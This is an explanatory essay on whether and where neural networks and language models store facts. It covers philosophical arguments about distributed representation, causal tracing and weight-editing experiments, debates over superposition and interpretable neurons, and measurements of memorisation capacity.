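- Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must stand for something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism must explain them. One mechanism should lie behind all the answers that put the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and another behind those that put the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin.
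- Syntactic structure: the related inputs must share some physical property that leads the system to process them in the same way.

Two networks can behave identically but differ in causal systematicity. One has memorised each question with its answer, while the other uses a common mechanism for all the questions about a landmark. An experimenter can tell them apart by altering their internal workings. Changing the common mechanism alters every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised pair alters only that answer.

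Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. The activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the inputs may share no property that could engage a common mechanism. Budding replies that the inputs don't need to share an identical property. Language models turn words into lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings, and this similarity may be enough for similar inputs to be processed in the same way.

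The eight-unit memory shows that this is possible in principle. Eight cues differ from p1 in exactly one unit. Each unit is wrong in one of these cues, so no unit has the same value in all eight. Yet the network settles into p1 from every cue, and these recoveries have a common cause, since subtracting p1's contributions stops them all.

Budding's evidence that language models meet the condition of causal systematicity comes from editing experiments. In these experiments, changing selected weights gave a model a new answer about one fact. The new answer mostly carried over to rewordings of the question, and unrelated answers mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, partly because neither result was perfect and partly because the common mechanism may span several layers.

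On this account, each stored item needs a common cause rather than the separate location it would have in a filing cabinet. That cause can consist of many weights that also serve other purposes, so it can be distributed across the network. The standard is still demanding, and the formula for pi meets it only in part. The formula is a common cause of all the digits, but nothing in it is responsible for the millionth digit alone, so a program that uses it tacitly knows a rule for producing the digits but not a list of them.

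### Separate beliefs in a network of 73 numbers

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, drew the most radical conclusion from distributed storage. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their beliefs and desires. Their argument concerns what would happen to it if the mind turned out to be a certain kind of network:

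1. Everyday psychology takes beliefs to be states that have meanings, that people can gain or lose one at a time, and that act separately, so that one belief can cause a conclusion while another stays idle.
2. In some networks, no separate part carries any one proposition, and the hidden units have no readable meaning of their own.
3. In such a network, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition caused an output.
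4. So if such networks are the right account of human belief and memory at the psychological level, and not merely of the brain machinery underneath, people have nothing in them that could be a belief.

The example for the first premise is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say he stayed at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about which belief did, even though he held both all along.

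For the second premise, they trained a network on sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas". Each proposition was a string of sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute. The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. It had 68 weights and five adjustable constants called biases, one for each hidden and output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

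The task is small, but a network without hidden units could not do it. Because "Fish have scales" is true and "Dogs have scales" is false, the inputs for "fish" would have to raise the output more than those for "dogs". But "Dogs have legs" is true and "Fish have legs" is false, which requires the opposite. The hidden units solve this problem by responding to combinations of animal and attribute, and each of them contributes to the network's answers for many propositions.

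Ramsey and colleagues then trained another network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. They took this as a further problem for everyday psychology, in which everyone who believes that dogs have fur counts as alike in some way that matters for explanation. Many networks can represent that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues saw nothing that those networks' weights and units had in common.

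The argument applies only if the mind is such a network, which Ramsey and colleagues do not claim. They remark that readers who find it absurd to deny that beliefs exist can instead use the argument to conclude that the mind is not such a network. They also admit that the last step requires judgement. When a theory changes, people sometimes conclude that its objects never existed, as with the fluid once supposed to explain heat, and sometimes that they had been wrong about real objects, as with the planets. A defender of beliefs can accept everything about the network and say that beliefs exist but are less separate than people thought.

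Ramsey and colleagues write that there is "a clear sense" in which their network has stored information about the propositions. They describe the storage as holistic and distributed throughout the network, and they deny that the items are separate. Their argument therefore does not support the claim that a network stores nothing.

### Replies to the argument about beliefs

Some critics questioned whether the network lacks separate parts for its propositions. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence over many memory addresses, making it hard to find by inspection, but someone who knew the system could erase only that sentence. A network might likewise have a scheme that nobody has discovered. Ramsey and colleagues concede that such a discovery would seriously undermine their argument, but they say the critics must show that it is likely. Researchers had few tools for looking in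 1990, so this reply depends on later evidence.

Others proposed that the belief is the pattern of hidden activations that a proposition produces. For "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and no other proposition produces exactly that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people keep beliefs they are not using. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials but have not thought about it today. The pattern, however, exists only while the network is processing that input. If the belief is the lasting disposition to produce the pattern, it persists, but Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one disposition helped produce a given answer while another did not.

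Andy Clark objected that the claim that networks with the same knowledge have nothing in common rests on comparing them at the wrong level. Networks that started training from different random weights may look unrelated when compared weight by weight. But researchers can also compare which inputs produce similar hidden activations, and by that measure the networks may group the inputs in the same way. Clark named his position "dog-legged realism". In a later exchange, Stich called it a clever proposal but still disagreed with it.

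Paul Smolensky disputed the same claim by arguing that what a network believes can correspond to a mathematical property of its weights as a whole. A network without hidden units, for example, would output "true" for "Dogs have fur" whenever the eight weights from the active inputs added up to more than a certain amount. Countless different sets of weights share this one property. With hidden units the property is more complicated, and a critic could ask whether it is still simple enough to mark out a natural kind.

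Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel disputed the premise about causes. Ramsey and colleagues seem to assume that if two representations share the same units and connections, whenever one is active the other must be too. Forster and Saidel offered a network as a counterexample.

The eight-unit memory provides a similar counterexample when the cue is p1 with its first unit flipped. When unit 1 updates, p1's contributions to the weights push it towards 1 with a strength of 7, and p2's push it towards −1 with a strength of 1. Unit 1 would still have changed to 1 without p2's contributions, but it would have stayed at −1 without p1's. The correction therefore depended on p1 and not on p2, although every connection involved carries contributions from both. So it can make sense to ask which item was responsible even when items share connections.

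This example is favourable because the storage rule adds one contribution per pattern, whereas backpropagation leaves no such record. With backpropagation, an experimenter could still test which training examples an answer depends on. Ramsey and colleagues found that their network correctly output "true" for "Cats have legs", which was not among the sixteen propositions. The experimenter could retrain it from the same starting weights without "Dogs have legs" and see whether the answer changed. A change would not show that separate states for the training examples interact inside the finished network, as Clouseau's beliefs are supposed to do.

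### Whether anyone can read the items off

An item may pass several tests of storage and still be unreadable to anyone who inspects the system, and Duede's doubts are about whether it can be read. Duede ranks models from fine-grained ones, in which most parts stand for something in the world, to highly idealised ones. A simple statistical formula that predicts weight from height and age is fine-grained, since nearly every term has a meaning. A lattice gas, which models a fluid as particles hopping between points on a grid, is highly idealised. Its overall flow resembles that of a real fluid, although the grid resembles nothing in the fluid. Duede places neural networks towards the idealised end.

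One of Duede's reasons is that methods for reading networks leave too many possibilities open. Image classifiers often rely on accidental regularities, such as the blurry backgrounds of wildlife photographs. If a map of the pixels that mattered to a classifier highlights an eagle's beak, a researcher may therefore be wrong to conclude that the network recognises beaks. Duede's other reason is that a unit's contribution depends on the accidents of training, so there is no reason to expect the unit to have a fixed meaning.

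This second reason also applies to the compressed archive. The bytes that encode the "hat" sentence depend on what else is in the archive and change when someone edits the "mat" sentence, so they have no fixed meaning, but the archive still stores the "hat" sentence. An unpacking program that works for any archive of that type can recover it, whereas the only ready-made way to get the content out of a trained network is to run the network and look at its answers. Duede's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that individual units have meanings, but it gives little support to the idea that the content is absent. Duede claims only that there was no good evidence for fine-grained representations in 2023, not that the content is absent.

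### The same dispute about human memory

Philosophers of memory disagree about similar questions. According to the causal theory of remembering, which C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher set out in 1966, a person remembers an event only if experiencing it left a trace in them that helps to produce the later recollection. Having experienced the event and describing it correctly now is not enough, because someone might completely forget a childhood accident and later learn about it from a parent's diary. The accident caused the diary entry, and the entry caused the present belief, but the person does not remember the accident.

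This adds the condition, missing from the four tests, that the item itself must have produced the state that preserves it. The formula for pi fails this condition because no digit of pi went into the formula. The eight-unit memory meets it because adding p1 partly determined its weights.

John Sutton argues that traces can be superposed and still do what the causal theory requires. On this view, a trace is a lasting disposition in connections that many experiences have shaped, rather than a separate record, and recollection naturally mixes the influence of one event with that of others. Sarah Robins objects that if the traces of many events blend into one set of connections, nothing in the person preserves the content of a particular event. The causal theory then loses the link it depends on and can no longer distinguish remembering from constructing something plausible.

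In the small memory, storing two half-patterns twice would have produced exactly the same 28 weights as storing p1 and p2, so the weights alone are not enough to tell which events occurred. This supports Robins if the trace itself has to identify its event. But a causal theory can also appeal to the actual history, just as a footprint comes from one particular boot even if another boot would have left the same print. With p1 and p2, the history makes clear which pattern a successful recall came from. When the network has also stored p3, which differs from p1 in one unit, the contributions of both p1 and p3 help it settle into p3, and there may be no good answer as to which one the recall came from. Whether a superposed trace connects a recollection to one event therefore depends on how similar the stored events are.

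Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Engrams reconsidered*, lists their criteria for one: learning produces a lasting change, something can later reactivate it, its content is the same at retrieval as when it was formed, and it lies dormant in between. These criteria resemble retention and recovery, and none of them requires a separate location. Researchers label the neurons that were active while an animal learned something. Reactivating those neurons often brings back the learned behaviour, and silencing or destroying them often prevents it.

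O'Sullivan does not think this amounts to finding a memory. The experiments identify cells that matter for a behaviour, but neuroscience has no agreed theory of what information those cells carry or in what form, and saying that they "store information" does not supply one. Applying the criterion that content stays the same therefore means assuming something the experiments do not measure. The objection applies only partly to networks. Because p1 is a list of eight numbers, anyone can compare what went in with what comes out, but making that comparison for the fact that Paris is the capital of France requires some view about what counts as the same content.

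Daniel Hutto denies that the brain stores any content. In his view, something has content only if it can be true or false, and a physical change that reliably follows from an event cannot be either. The rings of a tree depend on its age, but they are not a claim about it. Experiences change the brain, and the changes affect what a person later does and says, but claims about the past arise only when people talk about it in practices they learn from others.

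Hutto's view is compatible with everything a network's weights do. They can persist, produce the right answer and have a traceable history without any of this making them true or false. But the argument does not depend on information being distributed across the weights, and it applies equally to a filing cabinet. The ink on a customer's file is a physical effect of past events, and it too has meaning only because people have learned to read it. If this is a reason to deny that a neural network stores what it has learned, it is also a reason to deny that an ordinary computer stores its files and programs.

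## Where facts sit in language models

The eight-unit memory is distributed because of its storage rule. Gradient descent has no such rule, so it could in principle store a fact in one small part of a language model or spread it over the whole. Only measurement can show whether the first step of the five-step argument is true of real models. Some researchers disturb a model's activations to find out which ones an answer depends on. Others examine its neurons one at a time, and in late 2026 they were still arguing about how interpretable single neurons are.

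Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads these lists, together called the residual stream, and adds something to them. Every layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (also called an MLP), which works on each token separately. Like the "exclusive or" network, the feed-forward part has incoming weights, hidden units and outgoing weights, but it is much wider. In writing about language models, "neuron" usually means one of these hidden units.

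### Tracing one fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. They mostly used GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", it continues with "Seattle". To find the activations that this answer depends on, an experimenter runs the model many times:

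1. Run the model normally, and save all its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model now has little usable information about which building the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token in one layer put back the activations from the normal run. Let the later layers continue from there, and measure how far the probability recovers.
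4. Do the same for every other token and layer. The results form a map of the places where putting the activations back helps.

As an invented example, the probability might be 0.9 in the normal run, 0.1 in the noisy run and 0.5 after the experimenter restores one place. The noise lowers the probability by 0.8, and restoring that place recovers 0.4, half of the loss.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject, where "Needle" ends, recovered 8.7 points, just under half the loss and the most for any single place. Meng and colleagues then restored only what the feed-forward parts had added at that token, over a run of neighbouring layers, and recovered up to 6.6 points. Doing the same for attention recovered only 1.6.

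Restoring activations also helped near the end of the prompt. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of memory in brains and language models, describes an early site in the middle feed-forward layers and a later one that involves attention. The later site is expected because the answer has to reach the last token before the model can produce it. Meng and colleagues concluded from the early site that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

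### Whether a successful edit shows where a fact was

Meng and colleagues tested this idea by editing the model. A feed-forward part multiplies its hidden activations by a table of outgoing weights. They treated the table as an associative memory, in which one list of numbers (the key) brings back another (the value). The key here is the hidden activations at the end of "Needle", and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream. If *W* is the table, *k* is the key and *v* is a value that would lead to a different city, the simplest suitable change is

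*W*′ = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

where *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row and *k*ᵀ*k* is the sum of its squared numbers. The new table turns *k* into exactly *v*, while any key orthogonal to *k* still gets its old value. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, uses a refined version that does less damage to the keys common in ordinary text.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, each time replacing a true answer with a false one. The false answer became more probable than the true one in virtually every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit.

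These results look like strong evidence that the fact was in the edited layer. The edit is confined to one table in that layer, but the table has 6,400 × 1,600 weights, and the formula generally changes all 10.24 million of them. Within the table, the edited fact has no separate location, just as p1 had none in the eight-unit memory.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found a more serious problem. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, and about 650 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at different layers and how well an edit at each of those layers worked. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is strongest, but they did not. At layer 6, a usual place for editing this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative,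 at −0.13. The layer of the edit alone explained 94.7% of the variation in its success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing helped predict success in a task closer to the tracing experiment, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Even in that task, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

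Every layer adds to the same running lists of numbers, called the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what another layer contributes. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made the same point about a model's tendency to answer truthfully. Earlier work had identified certain attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, as the location of this tendency, and changing the activations there made answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best change at any given set of heads and found that changes at randomly chosen heads could work as well as adjusting the whole model. Because they studied a general tendency rather than a single fact, and changed activations rather than weights, their result does not show that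 Meng and colleagues were wrong about facts. It does mean that a successful edit is very weak evidence of location unless it is compared with edits elsewhere.

### Parts that retrieve and parts that store

Tracing restores activations, which disappear after use. If storing a fact requires at least retaining it, the fact must be in the weights that produce those activations, and tracing alone does not show which weights those are. The activations at layer 15 contain everything the first fifteen layers have added, so they may carry the information about Seattle even if the responsible weights are in several earlier layers.

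A tracing map of the eight-unit memory can mislead, because it shows what a particular cue was missing rather than where the pattern is. With the ambiguous cue, in which units 3 and 4 of p1 are both wrong, the network ends in p1 half of the time if the units update in random order. If an experimenter sets unit 3 back to its value in p1 before the updates begin, the sum at unit 4 is 6, so unit 4 becomes 1 whenever it updates, while units 5 and 6 stay at −1, and the network always ends in p1. Setting unit 1 to its value in p1 makes no difference, because the cue already had it right. A tracing map would therefore show a large effect at unit 3 and none at unit 1, even though p1 contributed to all 28 connections, including the seven that belong to unit 1.

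A part can also be necessary for an answer without storing any of it. If an attention head carries information about buildings to the end of the prompt, disabling it may prevent the model from answering "Seattle" for the Space Needle and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower, even though the head stores neither fact.

Salehjahromi and colleagues draw this distinction for brains as well. A neuron that becomes active during recall may store information, help to retrieve it, signal that something is familiar, or prepare a response. They warn that a strong causal effect may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than a component that holds the fact. Researchers can now make lasting changes to one association in a language model, but Salehjahromi and colleagues think nobody can yet delete one from a model or a brain without changing related knowledge. They also say the full path from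 a cue to the answer remains unclear in both.

One proposed experiment would trace an old association and its replacement through the layers of an edited model. If the old answer appears early and remains detectable after the new one becomes dominant, the edit has changed the model's output without removing the old answer. A model can also fail to answer while still retaining the knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

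### Why single neurons looked unreadable

A more direct approach would be to read the neurons themselves, but for years this seemed hopeless because many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A famous example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, but these explained more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons (1.7%), according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

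The usual explanation was the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out in its best-known form in 2022. They used small artificial networks to study when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A layer can do this if each feature is a direction in the activations and only a few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network has to represent three features. It can use the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's pair of numbers, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only the first feature is present, the sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are correctly 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and each of the two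 features gets a reading of about 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only when features rarely occur together.

Neither neuron represents a single feature here. The first is positive for one feature and negative for the other two, and the second is positive for one, negative for another and zero for the third. Larger layers have much more room for this kind of packing. In a layer with 4,096 neurons, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1.6% of a complete match.

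If networks pack features this way, it is largely an accident which features share a neuron. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers then study the features on this list instead of the neurons.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. With two features and two neurons, a network might use (1, 1) for one feature and (1, −1) for the other. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the network has as many neurons as features, and the two directions are orthogonal, so a later layer can separate the features perfectly. A neuron may also respond to two things because they share a property that nobody has noticed.

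### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this last possibility explains most of the famous cases. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI company that does interpretability research, and helped find the original examples of superposition while at OpenAI. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of the debate.

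Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the last layer, 99–100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, where the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts instead that neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated concepts, because the network has less room.

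In models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, called the gate and the up value. Its activation is SiLU(gate) × up, where the SiLU function leaves large positive gate values almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones almost to zero. If the gate is 2, SiLU(gate) is about 1.76, so an up value of 3 gives an activation of about 5.3, and an up value of −3 gives about −5.3. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed list of outgoing weights to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts what a positive one would add. Positive and negative activations can have different functions, and Cammarata counts them separately as two "poles" of the neuron.

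In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

Much here depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. In this account, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization, each new use of a neuron grows out of an old one. That makes the grouping of uses far less arbitrary than superposition would. But a chain of small steps can connect very different things, and someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would reasonably call them unrelated. It is also easier to trace the chain afterwards than to predict its next step.

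Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices, and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. The 90% figure is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. It is still far from 1.7%, although the two figures come from different models and tests.

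### What the neurons were tested for

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, gave more exact measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer's feed-forward part consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. So Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights to process any one token.

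When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused each neuron to become active and how later parts of the model used its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

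They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested how useful it was. Given the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the description alone. This recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have recovered. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which they probably could not have done if the descriptions merely summarised old examples.

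In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at facts, studying both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct becomes active in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Judged by these inputs, it is a good example of a polysemantic neuron, and an automatic description based on them does not mention "John". Yet in both cases the neuron has the same simple effect on the output, as it makes "John" more likely.

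In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less. This is a different measure from Cammarata's. A neuron that contributed one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another would pass it, because it never contributed both at once.

Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several interpretable paths. These paths also help explain why Hase and colleagues could change an answer by editing any of many layers. If one path is enough to produce an answer, disabling another may have little effect, while a strong new signal on any of them may change the result.

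Researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that small circuits of neurons can account for some of a model's behaviour. In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small sets of neurons carried the intermediate step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

### How much this settles

Several researchers thought Cammarata's essay promised too much. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and thought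 the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field.

Potts's objection was more persuasive in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements, although those cover only one model and come from the same company. Hilton's objection is compatible with nearly everything Cammarata reported. 90% of neuron poles could have one main function while almost nobody understood how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer, just as a person might know every word in a long contract and still be unable to say what it requires in a particular case. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

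How hard a model is to interpret also depends on the text it is given. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that people want to understand models largely to anticipate strange behaviour, so ordinary documents are the easy case, and suggests trying random phrases, malicious prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is a good reason to be cautious about predicting a model's behaviour, but it matters less for finding where models store common facts, since ordinary text is full of them.

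The most informative challenge so far came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a study of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Tigges and colleagues had fixed the share of neurons to keep and measured the rise in loss. This study fixed the rise at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In all four families of ordinary models, those without experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons rose in every family:

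| Family | Smallest and largest model | Increase in weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

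Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether one counts the share of neurons behind an answer or their number. The number matters more for checking every one of those neurons, and 286,000 is far too many to read by hand. The share is more relevant to the claim that everything in a network takes part in everything, and it is evidence against that claim.

The study also found that the 7.8% reported by Tigges and colleagues understated the share of neurons they kept, because it left out one expert, which processes every token and which they had left intact. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share to about 18%, or 12% with a better way of choosing which neurons to keep. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the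 model from Goodfire or tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

None of these counts measures how many neurons a single fact needs. To predict the next token, a model must handle grammar, style, topic and earlier text, and the 286,000 neurons cover all of these. Shone and Dunlap's "many" refers to facts, but finding a typical number for one fact would require the same measurement across many facts and models.

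### What "distributed" means if neurons are readable

The evidence rules out the strongest reading Duede considered, that every weight helps to compute every content. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more than 90% of the weights are not used to process a given token, because they belong to experts the router did not select. Even in the ordinary Gemma models, most neurons can be switched off at each token with little effect on the predictions. But the neurons that matter differ from token to token, so this doesn't mean that most of the model could be removed permanently.

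Facts are still distributed in a more moderate sense, in that many neurons carry each fact and a neuron such as the one for "John" helps with many facts. This is what Hinton and colleagues meant by a distributed representation, and their definition doesn't require the neurons to be unreadable. It seemed to only because the superposition hypothesis added the claim that the items sharing a neuron are unrelated.

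Whether a representation is local or distributed also depends on the item one is looking for, as it did with the half-patterns in the eight-unit memory. Llama's representation of the concept "John" may be fairly local, but its representation of the fact that John wrote the fourth Gospel is distributed, because the model also needs neurons that respond to Gospels, authors and the number four, or to something like them. Cammarata and the defenders of distributed representation can therefore both be right.

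Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the feed-forward neurons, where interference would create too much noise. This is plausible even though a model stores more facts than it has neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, but each has 12,288 weights (4,096 for each of its two incoming sums and 4,096 for its output). Different facts can also use different combinations of neurons. A hundred neurons allow 161,700 combinations of three, so the number of facts can greatly exceed the number of neurons even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

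This is a mixed result for Ramsey and colleagues' argument about beliefs. Language models still seem to have no separate part for each proposition, but the claim that their hidden units have no readable meaning is increasingly untrue. Researchers now have good evidence of a hidden scheme like the one critics of the argument proposed, though its readable parts are mostly concepts and small processing steps rather than whole propositions.

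An engineer looking for the fact that Paris is the capital of France should therefore expect to find a list of neurons rather than a single address. Many of these neurons would probably also help the model recall other facts about France, Paris or capital cities. The list might differ between the prompt "The capital of France is" and a question about where the French president works, and it would include neurons that help retrieve the fact but don't store it. The fact therefore has a location of a sort, though not a separate one. To conclude from this that it is "not stored anywhere", one would have to assume that storage requires a separate location.

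## Memorised text: what the weights contain, by measurement and in court

A model can say that Paris is the capital of France in many wordings, so it is hard to say exactly what it has stored. A long passage is easier to check, because anyone with the original can compare it with the model's output word by word. Researchers have measured how much information weights can hold and how much of particular books they do hold. Since late 2025, courts have also had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it.

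### How much fits into a weight

Information is measured in bits. Picking one item out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough. To count the bits of information in a model, researchers train it on invented data whose information content they know exactly.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of imaginary people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random, so a model could get them right only by remembering them. Specifying one of the 67,200 possible birth dates takes about 16 bits, and specifying all of one person's random details takes about 48. From the models' accuracy, they calculated that each model must have held at least about 2 bits per weight, a figure that was similar across many sizes and shapes of model. A model with 100 million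 weights could therefore learn roughly four million of these people.

The models reached 2 bits per weight only when training included each fact about 1,000 times. After 100 times they held about 1 bit per weight, and much less if most of the training text was junk. Meng and colleagues' tracing experiments pointed to the feed-forward parts of GPT-2, but models without any feed-forward parts also came close to 2 bits per weight, so other weights can evidently store facts too.

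In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings with no pattern. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and the whole string 704. If a trained model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, someone who has the model needs only −log₂ *p* bits to record that token. A model that gives every correct token in a string a probability of 1/4 reduces the string from 704 bits to 128, so it has memorised 576 bits of it.

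Researchers trained each model on larger and larger sets of strings until the total amount it memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equal to the information in 35,700 complete strings. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no text.

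*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight and uses it to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models. That may be too confident, since a similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8. The figure depends on the task and the training.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues raised a more basic challenge in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026). They trained very small models for up to 40,000 passes over sets of random facts and looked for the narrowest model that could learn each set perfectly. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a slightly wider model could learn many more. The researchers think earlier studies underestimated capacity because those studies used too little training and tuning.

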